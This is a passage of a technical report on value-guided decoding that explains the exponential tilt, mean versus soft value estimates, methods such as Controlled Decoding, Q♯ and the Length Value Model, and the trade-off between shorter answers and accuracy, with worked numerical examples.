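# Value-guided decoding: reweighting a language model's token choices by learned values, and the trade between answer quality and length

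## How a language model's token choices can be reweighted

Value-guided decoding steers a language model's output without changing the model. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, or piece of text. Value-guided decoding multiplies each probability by a factor based on a learned forecast of where that token would lead, and generation then continues as usual. The forecast may be of how helpful or safe the finished response will be, or of how much longer it will run. For length, a single number controls how strongly answers are shortened, and the practical question is how much accuracy is lost as a result.

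### From probabilities to text

Language models handle text as tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. From the prompt and the tokens generated so far (together, the *prefix*), the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, usually tens of thousands of them. A separate procedure, the decoding method, picks one token and appends it to the prefix, and the process repeats. The simplest decoding method surveyed in *Beyond Tokens* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) is greedy search, which always picks the most probable token. Sampling instead picks a token at random in proportion to the probabilities, so a token with probability 0.3 is picked about three times in ten. Users often adjust sampling with a temperature setting, which sharpens or flattens the probabilities, or restrict it to the few most likely tokens. Both adjustments use only the model's next-token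 probabilities and add no information about how the text will develop later.

Generation stops when the decoding method picks the end-of-sequence token, which is one entry in the vocabulary, or when the response reaches a preset limit. The length of a response therefore depends on many small token choices, most of which have no visible connection with stopping. For example, re-checking a sum lengthens the response well before the end-of-sequence token becomes likely.

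### What extra tokens cost and what they buy

Each token a language model generates takes time and memory. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (Patel and Singh, 2026) explains that each generation step rereads the model's weights from memory, along with a cache of intermediate results for all earlier tokens. For the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, that cache takes up 537 megabytes at about 4,000 tokens, or roughly 0.13 megabytes per token. At 128,000 tokens it would reach 17.2 gigabytes, more than the 16 gigabytes the weights take up. Memory traffic limits generation speed more than arithmetic does, so a response twice as long takes at least about twice as long to generate.

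Accuracy also rises with extra tokens, up to a point. In *When More Thinking Hurts*, Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026) made the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-32B reason for set numbers of tokens on 60 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. Accuracy rose from 28.2% at 500 tokens to 46.5% at 4,000 and 55.8% at 12,000, then fell to 54.9% at 16,000. The researchers attribute the late decline to "overthinking", and describe a counting problem where the reasoning had reached the correct answer, 220, by 4,000 tokens but had replaced it with 198 by 8,000. The overall decline is weak evidence of overthinking, however, because 0.9 points is about half a problem out of 60.

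Many curves of this kind can also mislead. Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026), in *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, point out that researchers often average accuracy over the responses still running at each length. Easy problems finish early, so the average can fall even if no answer gets worse. (The AIME curve above is not affected, because every problem stays in the average at every length.) In Zhou, Rong and Lin's runs of a 1.5-billion-parameter model on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, the responses still running between 2,048 and 4,096 tokens gained 8.5 points of accuracy, but the change in which responses remained lowered the average by 16.8 points. They also computed that an ideal stopping rule, with access to the correct answers, would raise accuracy by 1.8 points and save 39% of the tokens. On these numbers, the main reason to shorten responses is to save tokens, and a method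 that does so works well if it loses little accuracy.

### Value estimates and the exponential tilt

A *value estimate* is a number that a second, trained model computes from a prefix. It predicts the response's average final score, or its average remaining length, if the unmodified language model (the *base model*) continues from there. *FUDGE* (Yang and Klein, 2021) gives an example from verse, in which the second line of a couplet had to rhyme with "fear" on its tenth syllable. After seven syllables, "clear" was already a reasonable next word, but it would have come too early. The system produced "pretty" first, so that "clear" fell on the tenth syllable. A predictor trained on whole lines favoured this choice, although the next-token probabilities alone did not.

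A value estimate forecasts whether the finished answer will be correct, which differs from judging the text as it stands. Zhou, Rong and Lin imagine two half-finished solutions, each with a 50% chance of ending correctly if generation continues. If generation stopped immediately, the first would yield a correct answer 75% of the time and the second 25%. Both have the same value estimate, so an operator couldn't use it to decide which one to stop.

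The rule that turns value estimates into new probabilities is the *exponential tilt*. Write $p(x \mid s)$ for the base model's probability of token $x$ after prefix $s$, and $V(s,x)$ for the value estimate of the prefix with $x$ added. The new probability is

$$p_\lambda(x \mid s) = \frac{p(x \mid s)\, e^{\lambda V(s,x)}}{\sum_{x'} p(x' \mid s)\, e^{\lambda V(s,x')}}$$

The numerator raises or lowers each token's probability according to its value, and the denominator rescales the results so that they sum to one. The *steering coefficient* λ sets the strength of this adjustment. At λ = 0 the probabilities are the base model's. A positive λ favours tokens with higher values, and a negative λ favours tokens with lower ones.

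Suppose a response has just finished a calculation and only two tokens could come next. "Therefore" has probability 0.3 and value −0.14, and "Wait" has probability 0.7 and value −0.59. The values represent remaining length on a scale from −1 to 0, where values near 0 mean the end is close. Each token's weight is its probability times e^(λ × value). With λ = 5, "Therefore" gets 0.3 × e^(−0.70) ≈ 0.149 and "Wait" gets 0.7 × e^(−2.95) ≈ 0.037. Dividing each weight by their sum gives probabilities of about 0.80 and 0.20, so the token that was less likely is now more likely. With λ = 1, the probability of "Therefore" would rise only to 0.40, and with λ = 10 it would rise to 0.97. Only the difference between the two values matters, because a constant added to both cancels when the weights are divided by their sum.

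In *Length Value Model*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) looked for tokens that shift the predicted remaining length. They found that "wait", "think" and "try" went with longer continuations, and "therefore" and "clearly" with shorter ones. They write the coefficient as β and report negative settings as the ones that shorten responses. That sign contradicts their own formula, in which shorter continuations have higher values and so a positive coefficient favours them. This report always uses a positive λ for shortening.

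Scoring the whole vocabulary at every step would be slow, so implementations usually score only a *candidate set* of the K most likely tokens. Yang and Klein used K = 200. The methods in this family differ mainly in where the score comes from. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes the tilt as the common form of token-level guidance and the source of the score as the part that varies.

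### Measuring the change and what it costs

A strong tilt can push a model into text that it would almost never have produced, and quality may suffer in ways that the value estimate does not register. The usual measure of how far the new probabilities have moved is the *KL divergence* (after Kullback and Leibler):

$$D(p_\lambda \,\|\, p) = \sum_x p_\lambda(x \mid s)\, \log \frac{p_\lambda(x \mid s)}{p(x \mid s)}$$

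The divergence is zero when the two distributions agree and grows as the tilted one puts more probability on tokens that are unlikely under the base model. For "Therefore" and "Wait", it is about 0.02 at λ = 1, 0.54 at λ = 5 and 1.06 at λ = 10, using natural logarithms. Over the same settings, the average value of the chosen token rises from −0.41 to −0.23 to −0.15. Raising λ from 5 to 10 adds about as much divergence as raising it from 1 to 5, but increases the average value by less than half as much.

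Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, build their method on this trade-off. They choose the next-token distribution that maximises λ times the expected gain in value, minus the KL divergence, and prove that the tilt is the unique solution when the values are exact. In their experiments, they measure divergence over whole responses and focus on totals below 10, because above that the steered model shows clear signs of overfitting to the reward.

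Divergence is a proxy, however, and someone who wants shorter answers to mathematics problems can measure accuracy directly. Running the same test questions at several settings of λ gives an average length and an accuracy for each setting. The numbers below are invented.

| Setting | Average length (tokens) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| λ = 0 | 400 | 80% |
| λ = 2 | 300 | 78% |
| λ = 5 | 220 | 71% |
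| λ = 10 | 120 | 48% |
| λ = 0, with a prompt asking for brevity | 260 | 66% |

The prompt asking for brevity is *dominated* on length and accuracy, because λ = 5 gives answers that are both shorter and more often correct. The other four points form the *quality-length frontier*, the best accuracy reached at each average length. The choice among them depends on how much accuracy one would give up to save a token. In this example, saving the first hundred tokens lowers accuracy by two points, and saving the last hundred lowers it by 23.

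*Compute-Accuracy Pareto Frontiers for Open-Source Reasoning Large Language Models* (Prucs, Csutora and colleagues, 2025) plotted the same type of frontier for 19 models, using arithmetic operations per question instead of length. Accuracy levelled off early on school-level arithmetic and much later on competition problems. A frontier measured on easy questions is therefore a poor guide to how much the answer to a hard question can be shortened without losing accuracy.

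### Tendencies and hard constraints

Tilting changes the odds, but for any finite λ it never reduces a candidate's nonzero probability to zero. At λ = 5, "Wait" is still drawn one time in five, and a long response contains hundreds of such draws. Yang and Klein say that their method cannot guarantee the desired attribute in every output, partly because the predictor is approximate and partly because it scores only 200 candidates.

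A hard constraint is a requirement that every output must meet, and it calls for a different mechanism. Some constraints can be checked at each word. For example, a program that writes verse can keep to a metre by rejecting any word that breaks it. Maximum length can also be checked this way, but topic and formality cannot, because no single word settles them. A *hard token budget* always enforces a maximum length by stopping generation at a fixed number of tokens, but it does so regardless of content and can cut off a response one line before its answer. For exact, minimum and maximum lengths, Zhang and colleagues use a separate rule instead of the tilt. For an exact target, this rule picks the candidate whose predicted remaining length is closest to the number of tokens left.

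Commercial systems offer both sorts of control. Anthropic's documentation page *Effort* describes a setting that trades thoroughness for fewer tokens in its Claude models, and calls it "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget". A developer who needs a guaranteed ceiling has to set a second parameter, max_tokens, which is a hard limit on total output.

### Where the method came from and why alignment researchers use it

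Adding a learned prediction to token scores dates back at least to *Learning to Decode for Future Success* (Li, Monroe and Jurafsky, 2017). Li and colleagues trained a small network to predict the number of words left and used it to make a dialogue system produce replies of a chosen length. Ordinary search, forced to the same length, padded its replies with strings such as "go go go". FUDGE (2021) multiplies each token's probability by the predicted probability that the finished text will have some attribute. This is Bayes' rule, and it is also the tilt with λ = 1 and the logarithm of that predicted probability as the value. Controlled Decoding, first circulated in 2023, extended the idea from yes-or-no attributes to any numerical reward and connected it to the KL objective. Han, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024) independently arrived at the same rule in *Value Augmented Sampling for Language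 Model Alignment and Personalization*. In one of their experiments, the average number of words per reply fell steadily as the coefficient rose. The Length Value Model (2026) predicts only the remaining length, using value models of up to 32 billion parameters trained on mathematics, code and general instructions.

Most standard methods for making models behave as people intend train the intended behaviour into the weights, so changing the strength of a preference requires another training run. With a tilt, the operator can change λ between requests. Han and colleagues also combined separate value estimates for three qualities of a summary in a weighted sum at generation time, with no joint training. The method doesn't require access to the model's weights. They steered GPT-3.5 through OpenAI's public interface, using only the probabilities of its five most likely tokens, and raised its success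 rate at operating a home-search tool from 62.8% to 84.5%. Mudgal and colleagues found that a value model trained for one base model still helped when they attached it to another.

Setting λ to zero restores the base model exactly, which makes it easy to compare behaviour with and without the guidance, or to withdraw guidance that turns out to do harm. This also limits what a safety tilt can protect against, because the base model keeps all its original tendencies and anyone who controls the decoding software can run it without the tilt.

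## The reweighting rule when the value estimate is exact

A value estimate is exact if, for every prefix, it equals the *mean value*, which is the average final reward over all the ways the base model might finish the response. With exact mean values, the exponential tilt is provably the best way to choose a single token under a trade-off that penalises divergence from the base model at that token alone. Methods that train a model's weights usually penalise divergence over the whole response. Under that trade-off, the best rule is still an exponential tilt, but it uses a different value, and the two values can lead to different token choices even when both are free of error.

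### Deriving the tilt for one token

Fix a prefix $s$ and let $q$ be any distribution over the next token. Mudgal and colleagues look for the $q$ that maximises

$$J(q) = \lambda\Big(\sum_x q(x)\,V(s,x) - V(s)\Big) - D(q \,\|\, p)$$

The bracket is the gain in expected reward from choosing the next token with $q$ and then letting the base model finish. For $q = p$ the gain is zero, because the mean value of a prefix is the average of the mean values one token later. $V(s)$ does not depend on $q$, so the maximisation can ignore it. Writing $\lambda V(s,x)$ as the logarithm of $e^{\lambda V(s,x)}$ then merges the two remaining terms:

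$$\lambda \sum_x q(x)V(s,x) - D(q\,\|\,p) = \sum_x q(x)\log\frac{p(x \mid s)\,e^{\lambda V(s,x)}}{q(x)}$$

The products $p(x \mid s)\,e^{\lambda V(s,x)}$ do not sum to one. Call their sum $Z$. Dividing each product by $Z$ gives exactly the tilted distribution $p_\lambda$, and the expression becomes

$$\log Z - D(q \,\|\, p_\lambda)$$

Only the second term depends on $q$. The divergence reaches its minimum, zero, only at $q = p_\lambda$, which is therefore the unique maximiser.

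The choice between "Therefore" and "Wait" at λ = 5 gives a numerical check. With the constant $V(s)$ left out of all scores, keeping the probabilities at 0.3 and 0.7 scores −2.28. Always picking "Therefore" has a higher expected value, but scores −1.90 after subtracting its divergence of 1.20. The tilt's probabilities of 0.80 and 0.20 score −1.68, the highest score any split can reach.

*Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (2026) derives the same formula by fixing a required expected value and finding the distribution that meets it with the least divergence. λ is then whatever number makes the expected value meet the requirement. Expected value rises strictly with λ unless all tokens have the same value, so each attainable target corresponds to one λ. In the running example, a required average of −0.23 means λ = 5. The same target would require a different λ at another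 prefix. If an operator instead holds λ fixed, the weight on divergence relative to value stays constant and the expected value varies across prefixes.

### Learning the mean value

Nobody can compute the average over all continuations, so a second model has to learn it. Mudgal and colleagues give two training methods.

The first, CD-FUDGE, takes its name from Yang and Klein's system. The developer samples a response from the base model, scores it, and uses that one score as the regression target at every prefix of the response. For a response with reward $r$ and prefixes $s_1, s_2, \dots$, the loss is

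$$\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_t \big(V_\theta(s_t) - r\big)^2$$

A response of 200 tokens supplies 200 training pairs, all with the same target. Each target is noisy, because a good prefix can still end badly. But squared error is smallest when the prediction equals the average target, which for base-model responses is the prefix's mean value. Mudgal and colleagues prove that the gradient of this loss equals, on average, the gradient of a regression on the true mean values, and that training converges under certain conditions. One of these, the Polyak–Łojasiewicz inequality, rules out points where the gradient is zero but the loss is above its minimum, and a large neural network is not guaranteed to satisfy it. The argument also requires that the base model wrote the responses, because text from another writer would train the value model to predict how that writer's continuations turn out.

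The second method, CD-Q, uses the relation between neighbouring prefixes:

$$V(s) = \sum_x p(x \mid s)\,V(s,x)$$

At the end of a response, $V$ is the reward. During training, the developer computes the right-hand side from the value model's current predictions, holds the result fixed, and moves the prediction for $s$ towards it. Suppose the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and two tokens can follow a prefix, with probabilities 0.3 and 0.7 and predicted values 0.9 and 0.4. The CD-Q target is 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.55. The CD-FUDGE target would be 1 or 0, depending on whether the sampled response was correct.

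Averaging over next tokens removes much of the noise. It also allows training on text that the base model did not write, although the developer still needs the base model's probabilities at every prefix. But early in training, the targets come from an untrained value model. The actual reward is available only at the end of a response, and its effect spreads back to earlier prefixes one token at a time. In a test of predicted response lengths, Mudgal and colleagues found CD-FUDGE's predictions much noisier than CD-Q's.

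Value Augmented Sampling, the method of Han and colleagues, falls between the two. It uses TD(λ), a standard temporal-difference learning technique in which λ is a mixing weight unrelated to the steering coefficient. The target is the final reward when λ is 1, as in CD-FUDGE, and the prediction one token later when λ is 0. Han and colleagues used 0.95 or 0.98, and a test on summaries with λ at 0 gave slightly worse results.

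The value model reads the prefix with one candidate token appended and returns one number. A network that returned values for all 32,000 tokens in a single pass would take less compute to run, but rare tokens hardly occur in the training data, so its values for them stay arbitrary. In the reported experiments, even the best network of this type performed worse than the one-number design.

Han and colleagues therefore score only a candidate set and give every other token the average value of the candidates. Performance dropped considerably when they removed this averaging step. If unscored tokens kept their original weight while all the candidates had values around −0.5, as can happen on the −1 to 0 length scale, every unscored token would gain a twelvefold advantage over the candidates at λ = 5, regardless of its effect on length.

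### Whole responses and the soft value

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard way of training a model towards preferred behaviour, also trades reward against KL divergence, but measures both over whole responses. The algebra above also applies with complete responses $y$ in place of tokens, and the best distribution is $q^*(y) \propto p(y)\,e^{\lambda r(y)}$. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) treats sampling from this distribution as the central problem of steering at generation time.

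A decoder has to sample it one token at a time, because there are far too many responses to list. *Frustratingly Simple Black-Box Adaptation of Language Models via Logit Bias* (2026) derives the exact next-token rule. First split the probability of a response into three factors: the prefix, the next token and the rest. Then add up $p(y)\,e^{\lambda r(y)}$ over every possible rest. The prefix factor is the same for all next tokens and cancels, which leaves

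$$q^*(x \mid s) \propto p(x \mid s)\;\mathbb{E}_p\big[e^{\lambda r(y)} \mid s, x\big]$$

The *soft value* is the logarithm of this average, divided by λ:

$$\tilde V_\lambda(s,x) = \frac{1}{\lambda}\log \mathbb{E}_p\big[e^{\lambda r(y)} \mid s,x\big]$$

Substituting it gives $q^*(x \mid s) \propto p(x \mid s)\,e^{\lambda \tilde V_\lambda(s,x)}$, which is the same tilt with the soft value in place of the mean value.

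Exact token-level values can make sampling from $q^*$ much faster. Without a value model, one can sample from $q^*$ by drawing complete responses and accepting each with a probability that depends on its reward. Rohatgi and colleagues point out that this may take $2^H$ draws for a response of $H$ tokens, even when the optimum at most doubles the probability of any single token. With exact values, the work grows roughly in proportion to $H$.

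A small example shows how the mean value and the soft value differ. The base model picks A or B as the first token, each with probability 0.5. A always leads to a reward of 0.5. After B, the model picks one of two second tokens with equal probability, one earning 1 and the other 0. A and B both have a mean value of 0.5, so the mean-value tilt leaves the first choice at 50/50 for every λ. But their average exponentiated rewards differ, and at λ = 4 they are e² ≈ 7.4 for A and (e⁴ + 1)/2 ≈ 27.8 for B. The whole-response optimum therefore picks B with probability 27.8 / (7.4 + 27.8) ≈ 0.79. The corresponding soft values are 0.5 for A and 0.83 for B.

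B is better because it leaves the decoder another choice. At the second step both rules pick the token worth 1 with probability 0.98, so B followed by guided decoding earns far more than 0.5. The mean value is the right forecast if guidance stops after the next token, but if guidance continues, the right forecast is the soft value, which includes a deduction for the further divergence that guidance causes.

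At λ = 4, the mean-value tilt earns 0.74 on average, with a whole-response divergence of 0.30, and the soft-value tilt earns 0.88, with a divergence of 0.66. For a fairer comparison, we can lower λ to 2.4 for the soft-value tilt, which brings its divergence to about 0.30 and its average to 0.77. The mean-value tilt cannot reach 0.77 even with a higher λ, because it still picks A half the time and so can never earn more than 0.75.

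For small λ, the soft value is approximately the mean value plus λ/2 times the variance of the reward. The two rules therefore nearly agree when λ is small or the reward varies little. In the example at λ = 1, the optimum picks B with probability 0.53. Between two tokens with the same average remaining length, the variance term favours the one whose endings are sometimes very short and sometimes very long, because later steering can select the short ones.

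### The argument against mean values

Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Q♯* (pronounced "Q-sharp"), argue that Controlled Decoding and Value Augmented Sampling use the wrong value. Their counterexample is a tree with two branches. The left branch always earns 0.1. On the right branch, the base model earns 1 with probability 0.05 and otherwise gets 0. The mean values are therefore 0.1 and 0.05, so as λ grows, the mean-value tilt settles on the left branch and earns 0.1, while the soft-value tilt settles on the right branch and the path that earns 1. With equal starting odds, the soft-value tilt also favors the left branch when λ is below about 1.4, because the reward of 1 doesn't yet justify the divergence needed to reach it.

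Zhou and colleagues add a theorem that the mean-value rule can also end up further from the base model. As λ grows, they give the divergence as log(1/$p_L$) for the mean-value rule and log(1/$p_R$) for theirs, where $p_L$ and $p_R$ are the base model's probabilities of going left and right. These figures count only the first choice. Their rule must also pick out the one-in-twenty path on the right, which adds log 20 ≈ 3.0 to its divergence. The mean-value rule therefore diverges more only if the base model goes left less than a twentieth as often as it goes right. The theorem's conclusion still holds for a sufficiently small $p_L$, but soft values do better on both reward and divergence in fewer cases than the proof suggests.

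This criticism applies more strongly to Han and colleagues than to Mudgal and colleagues. In their central proposition, Han and colleagues present the mean-value tilt as the solution to a problem that limits how far the whole policy moves from the base model. But in the proof, they impose the limit separately at every prefix and optimise each token as if the choices at other positions were fixed, so they establish only the one-token result.

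### When rewards are only right or wrong

Many tasks have a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. If $m$ is the chance that the base model succeeds from a prefix, the average exponentiated reward is $1 + m(e^\lambda - 1)$. The soft value then depends only on $m$, which is also the mean reward, so both rules always give the same token the higher value but differ in how strongly they favor it.

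When λ = 10 and two candidate tokens have success chances of 0.9 and 0.6, the mean-value tilt multiplies the odds in favour of the first by e³ ≈ 20, and the soft-value tilt multiplies them by 1.5. If the chances are 0.10 and 0.05, the factors are about 1.6 and 2.0. No single λ makes the mean-value rule match these soft-value factors for both pairs, because the first pair needs λ ≈ 1.4 and the second needs λ ≈ 14. Compared with the optimum, any one setting favours the better token too strongly where success is likely or too weakly where it is rare.

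Under the soft-value rule, the factor cannot exceed the ratio of the two success chances, however large λ becomes. In the limit of large λ, the rule multiplies each token's probability by its chance of success, as FUDGE does.

### How Q♯ learns the soft value, and what it achieved

The soft value depends on λ, so a model trained to predict it directly would work for only one value of λ. Zhou and colleagues instead train a model to predict the whole distribution of final rewards from each prefix, then compute the soft value from that distribution for any λ. For right-or-wrong tasks, the distribution is a single probability, and training is ordinary classification. For other rewards, the model predicts a histogram.

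Zhou and colleagues collect the training data in rounds. In each round, the current guided decoder writes a response up to a random point, the base model finishes it, and the final reward becomes the training label. This way, the value model is trained on the kind of prefix it will later have to score. The base model writes the endings because the soft value is an average over base-model continuations, so the labels would be wrong if another model wrote them. They prove that the resulting decoder approaches the whole-response optimum if the model class contains the true reward distribution.

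In the main experiments, Zhou and colleagues used a value model with about 1 billion parameters to guide two 8-billion-parameter versions of Llama, with λ = 10. They compared Q♯ with a mean-value baseline that represents both Controlled Decoding and Value Augmented Sampling, testing on MATH-500 and GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems.

| Base model and test set | Pass@1, base model | Pass@1, mean value | Pass@1, Q♯ | KL, mean value | KL, Q♯ |
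|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, GSM8K | 69.1% | 77.8% | 78.4% | 6.39 | 2.65 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K | 82.9% | 84.5% | 85.1% | 7.43 | 3.67 |
| Llama 3 8B, MATH | 25.4% | 24.9% | 27.1% | 15.27 | 7.14 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MATH | 43.9% | 45.3% | 46.7% | 26.8 | 8.69 |

The mean-value rule diverged two to three times as far from the base model as Q♯ did in every row. When Zhou and colleagues raised λ on GSM8K validation problems, the mean-value rule's divergence rose steeply and its accuracy fell below that of the unguided model, while Q♯ remained stable. This pattern is consistent with the odds calculation above, since GSM8K answers are either right or wrong and only the mean-value factor grows without limit.

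The accuracy results are weaker evidence. Q♯ leads in all four rows, but by only 0.6 to 2.2 points, and each accuracy figure has a standard error of about one point on GSM8K and two on the MATH problems. Other design choices had effects of similar size. On validation problems, training by classification instead of squared error added 0.9 points on GSM8K and 2.0 on MATH, and a second round of data added a little over one point on each. On GSM8K, either kind of guidance produced most of the gain over the base model.

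The same small value models also helped much larger base models. Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy on MATH rose from 60.6% to 63.1% with a 1-billion-parameter value model and to 64.1% with a 3-billion-parameter one. For the older Llama 3 70B, the gains were about one point, but the accuracy of a majority vote over eight answers fell from 55.6% to 55.3% with the larger value model.

In one experiment, the task was to find the path from the centre of a star-shaped graph to a given end point. The base model had learned a shortcut from ordinary training, which was to pick a first step at random and follow that arm to its end. With five arms, this works one time in five. Q♯ and the mean-value baseline both reached nearly perfect accuracy, whereas two methods that retrain the weights did no better than the shortcut and a third fell to zero. This result supports guidance by values in general, but it doesn't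 show which kind of value works better, because a wrong first step almost always fails and a right one almost always succeeds, so either rule makes the correct choice.

### Guided continuations as a third kind of value

A separate objection concerns the text the value model learns from. *Transfer Q Star* (2024) argued that the exact rule needs values under the optimal guided decoder, which nobody has. In *Evolutionary Guided Decoding*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) respond by training the value model in rounds. They sample four responses per prompt from the base model and fit a value model, then sample again with guidance at λ = 2 and refit. They report higher rewards than earlier value-guided methods on summaries, dialogue and instruction following.

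Liu and colleagues' guided decoder writes both the beginning and the ending of each response, so the labels no longer estimate either of the values above. The paper defines the ideal value as the expected reward under the optimal guided decoder, with no deduction for divergence. In the example with A and B, this value is 0.98 for B, and tilting by it at λ = 4 would pick B with probability 0.87, above the optimal 0.79. Better coverage of the prefixes that guided decoding visits may still outweigh this bias in practice. Q♯ gets this coverage without the bias because the base model writes the endings.

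### The case for keeping mean values

Mudgal and colleagues never claimed to solve the whole-response problem, and in a remark directly after their theorem they call their token-level formulation "more restrictive than the sequence-level RL" behind RLHF. They also note that measuring divergence over whole responses favours the trained methods they compare against, which optimise that quantity directly. The token-level tilt still gave a better trade-off than those methods when the reward was response length, though it added little on helpfulness. Zhou and colleagues are therefore right that the mean-value rule does not solve the whole-response problem, but their criticism does not invalidate the theorem.

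Mean values also have practical advantages. Each token needs only one mean value, which can be used with every λ. Mean values of different rewards also add up, so a weighted sum of them, like the one Han and colleagues used for summaries, is the exact mean value of the combined reward. Soft values add up only if the rewards vary independently. Otherwise, combining them exactly would need a model of how the rewards vary together.

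Soft values can also be harder to estimate when many different rewards are possible. At λ = 10, a continuation with reward 1 gets about 22,000 times the weight of one with reward 0, so the average may depend on a few rare samples. Right-or-wrong rewards avoid this problem because the value model only has to estimate a probability.

Researchers still use both the soft value and the expected future reward. *PITA* (2025) uses the soft value and describes its optimality as well established. *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering* (2026) reweights by expected future reward and scores only the most likely tokens, much as Han and colleagues did.

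### Adding a temperature

Papagiannis, Grama and Szpankowski (2026), in *The Optimal Decoder is Tilted Temperature*, offer what looks like a competing answer. They maximise the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct, subject to two limits. The sampling distribution must keep a minimum entropy, so that the samples differ from one another, and the text must on average remain plausible to the base model. The optimal rule is

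$$q^*(x \mid s) \propto \big(p(x \mid s)\,e^{\eta V(s,x)}\big)^{1/T}$$

where $\eta$ is the steering coefficient and $T$ a temperature. Their $V$ is the logarithm of a sum of exponentiated rewards over all continuations. At $T = 1$ it is exactly the soft value, and the rule is the one that Zhou and colleagues use.

The temperature appears because Papagiannis and colleagues split the KL penalty into two parts. KL divergence equals cross-entropy, which measures how implausible the text is to the base model, minus entropy. An ordinary KL penalty weights both parts equally, which gives $T = 1$. If diversity matters more, as it does when someone can draw many answers and check them all, entropy gets more weight and the optimal temperature rises. The result generalises the soft-value rule and does not support mean values as the optimum for whole responses. At temperatures other than 1, the value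 itself changes because its sum runs over reweighted continuations, so an operator can't learn a soft value at $T = 1$ and just adjust the temperature afterwards.

If correctness rises linearly with the base model's own average log-probability, reweighting tokens by their learned values is redundant, and ordinary temperature sampling comes close to the optimum. On two code-generation benchmarks, a decoder built on this assumption roughly matched sampling at a tuned fixed temperature.

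A second decoder, which used a learned forecast of success and a short look-ahead, came first in 16 of 18 comparisons. Its largest gains were on MBPP, a set of short Python tasks, where a 1.5-billion-parameter model solved 54.5% of problems within five attempts, up from 36.7%. Several other gains were smaller than the spread between runs, and each test set had only 64 problems. None of the competing decoders used a mean-value tilt, so these experiments add no evidence to Zhou and colleagues' comparison between mean and soft values.

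## Turning remaining length into a learned value

Unlike helpfulness or correctness, length can serve as a reward without anyone judging it. Once a sampled response ends, the number of tokens that remained at each position is known, so the response supplies its own training labels. But the same model can stop after ten tokens or continue for 20,000, and if a network learns the raw count by squared error, the few longest responses dominate the loss. In the Length Value Model (LenVM), Zhang and colleagues convert the count to a scale from −1 to 0. The shape of that scale determines how strongly LenVM can steer at different points in a response.

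### From a token count to a bounded value

Each generated token earns a small negative reward, −(1 − γ), where γ is a discount factor just below 1. A reward that comes k tokens later counts only γ^k times as much. With $l$ tokens remaining, the discounted rewards add up to

$$G(l) = -(1-\gamma)\big(1 + \gamma + \dots + \gamma^{\,l-1}\big) = -(1-\gamma^{\,l})$$

This return is 0 when nothing remains and approaches −1 as the remaining length grows. LenVM predicts the mean of this return. To keep predictions between −1 and 0, the network's last layer computes an unrestricted number $z$ and outputs $-\sigma(z)$, where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the sigmoid function, which always lies between 0 and 1.

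γ determines which lengths can be distinguished on the scale. Zhang and colleagues use 0.997 for Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models and 0.9998 for the newer Qwen3 models.

| Tokens remaining | Value at γ = 0.997 | Value at γ = 0.9998 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | −0.030 | −0.002 |
| 100 | −0.260 | −0.020 |
| 300 | −0.594 | −0.058 |
| 1,500 | −0.989 | −0.259 |
| 5,000 | −1.000 | −0.632 |
| 20,000 | −1.000 | −0.982 |

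In the running example, the values of −0.14 for "Therefore" and −0.59 for "Wait" correspond to about 50 and 300 remaining tokens at γ = 0.997. At that setting, the value covers half its range by 231 remaining tokens and 99% by about 1,530. At γ = 0.9998, it reaches those points at about 3,470 and 23,000 tokens. Zhang and colleagues set γ so that the 99% point falls at the 99th percentile of generation length, so about one response in a hundred is longer. Beyond that point, the value barely changes with remaining length. At γ = 0.997, for example, the values of prefixes with 3,000 and 5,000 tokens left differ by about 0.0001.

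A larger γ separates the values of long remaining lengths more but those of short ones less. The values for 10 and 20 remaining tokens differ by 0.029 at γ = 0.997 and by only 0.002 at γ = 0.9998. When Zhang and colleagues measured prediction errors at four points in the response, larger values of γ did better early on and smaller values did better near the end. These measurements fit the formula, but Zhang and colleagues explain them by saying that a larger γ compresses long lengths more aggressively, which is the reverse of what the formula implies.

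### Training on sampled responses

The training prompts come from three public datasets, with 1.42 million examples of Python coding, 529,000 of general chat and 103,000 of mathematics. The base model writes up to 16 responses per prompt. Training then follows the CD-FUDGE recipe, except that each token has its own label, $-(1 - \gamma^l)$, where $l$ is the remaining length, counted from the finished response.

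Zhang and colleagues also considered targets that rely partly on the value model's own later predictions, but found that the full observed return worked best. Mudgal and colleagues' length test suggested the opposite, since CD-Q was less noisy there. The amount of data may explain the difference. LenVM's validation loss fell with more responses per prompt, as one would expect if extra samples average out the noise in single responses. It also fell with more prompts and larger value models.

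A developer could average the loss within each response before averaging across responses, so that a 2,000-token response counts no more than a 100-token one. But the value model would then learn to predict shorter responses than the base model writes. Suppose half the responses to a prompt take 100 tokens and half take 500. At γ = 0.997 their returns are −0.26 and −0.78, so the correct value at the prompt is −0.52. Averaging within responses gives the prompt position a weight of 1/100 in the short responses and 1/500 in the long ones, which moves the prediction with the smallest loss to −0.35.

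Zhang and colleagues prove that any weight that depends only on the current prefix leaves the target for that prefix unchanged, because it multiplies every possible ending equally. A weight that depends on the length of the finished response generally shifts the target, so they give every token the same weight. Long responses still contribute more training positions, but at any one prefix, short and long endings count in proportion to how often they occur.

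Zhang and colleagues also tried raw length, length divided by the maximum, and the logarithm of length as targets. The discounted return gave the lowest average error in tokens throughout training, followed by log length. Dividing by the maximum did badly partly because it squeezes the common short lengths into a narrow band near zero. They credit the discounted return's advantage partly to the link between each token's value and the next. But their training uses full observed returns rather than that link, so the advantage more likely comes from how the discounted return spaces out different lengths.

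Other choices mattered less. Mixing responses to different prompts within a training batch worked slightly better than grouping responses by prompt. Three number formats, two of them 16-bit, gave nearly identical loss curves.

### Converting values back into tokens

Solving the formula for $l$ turns a value into a length estimate:

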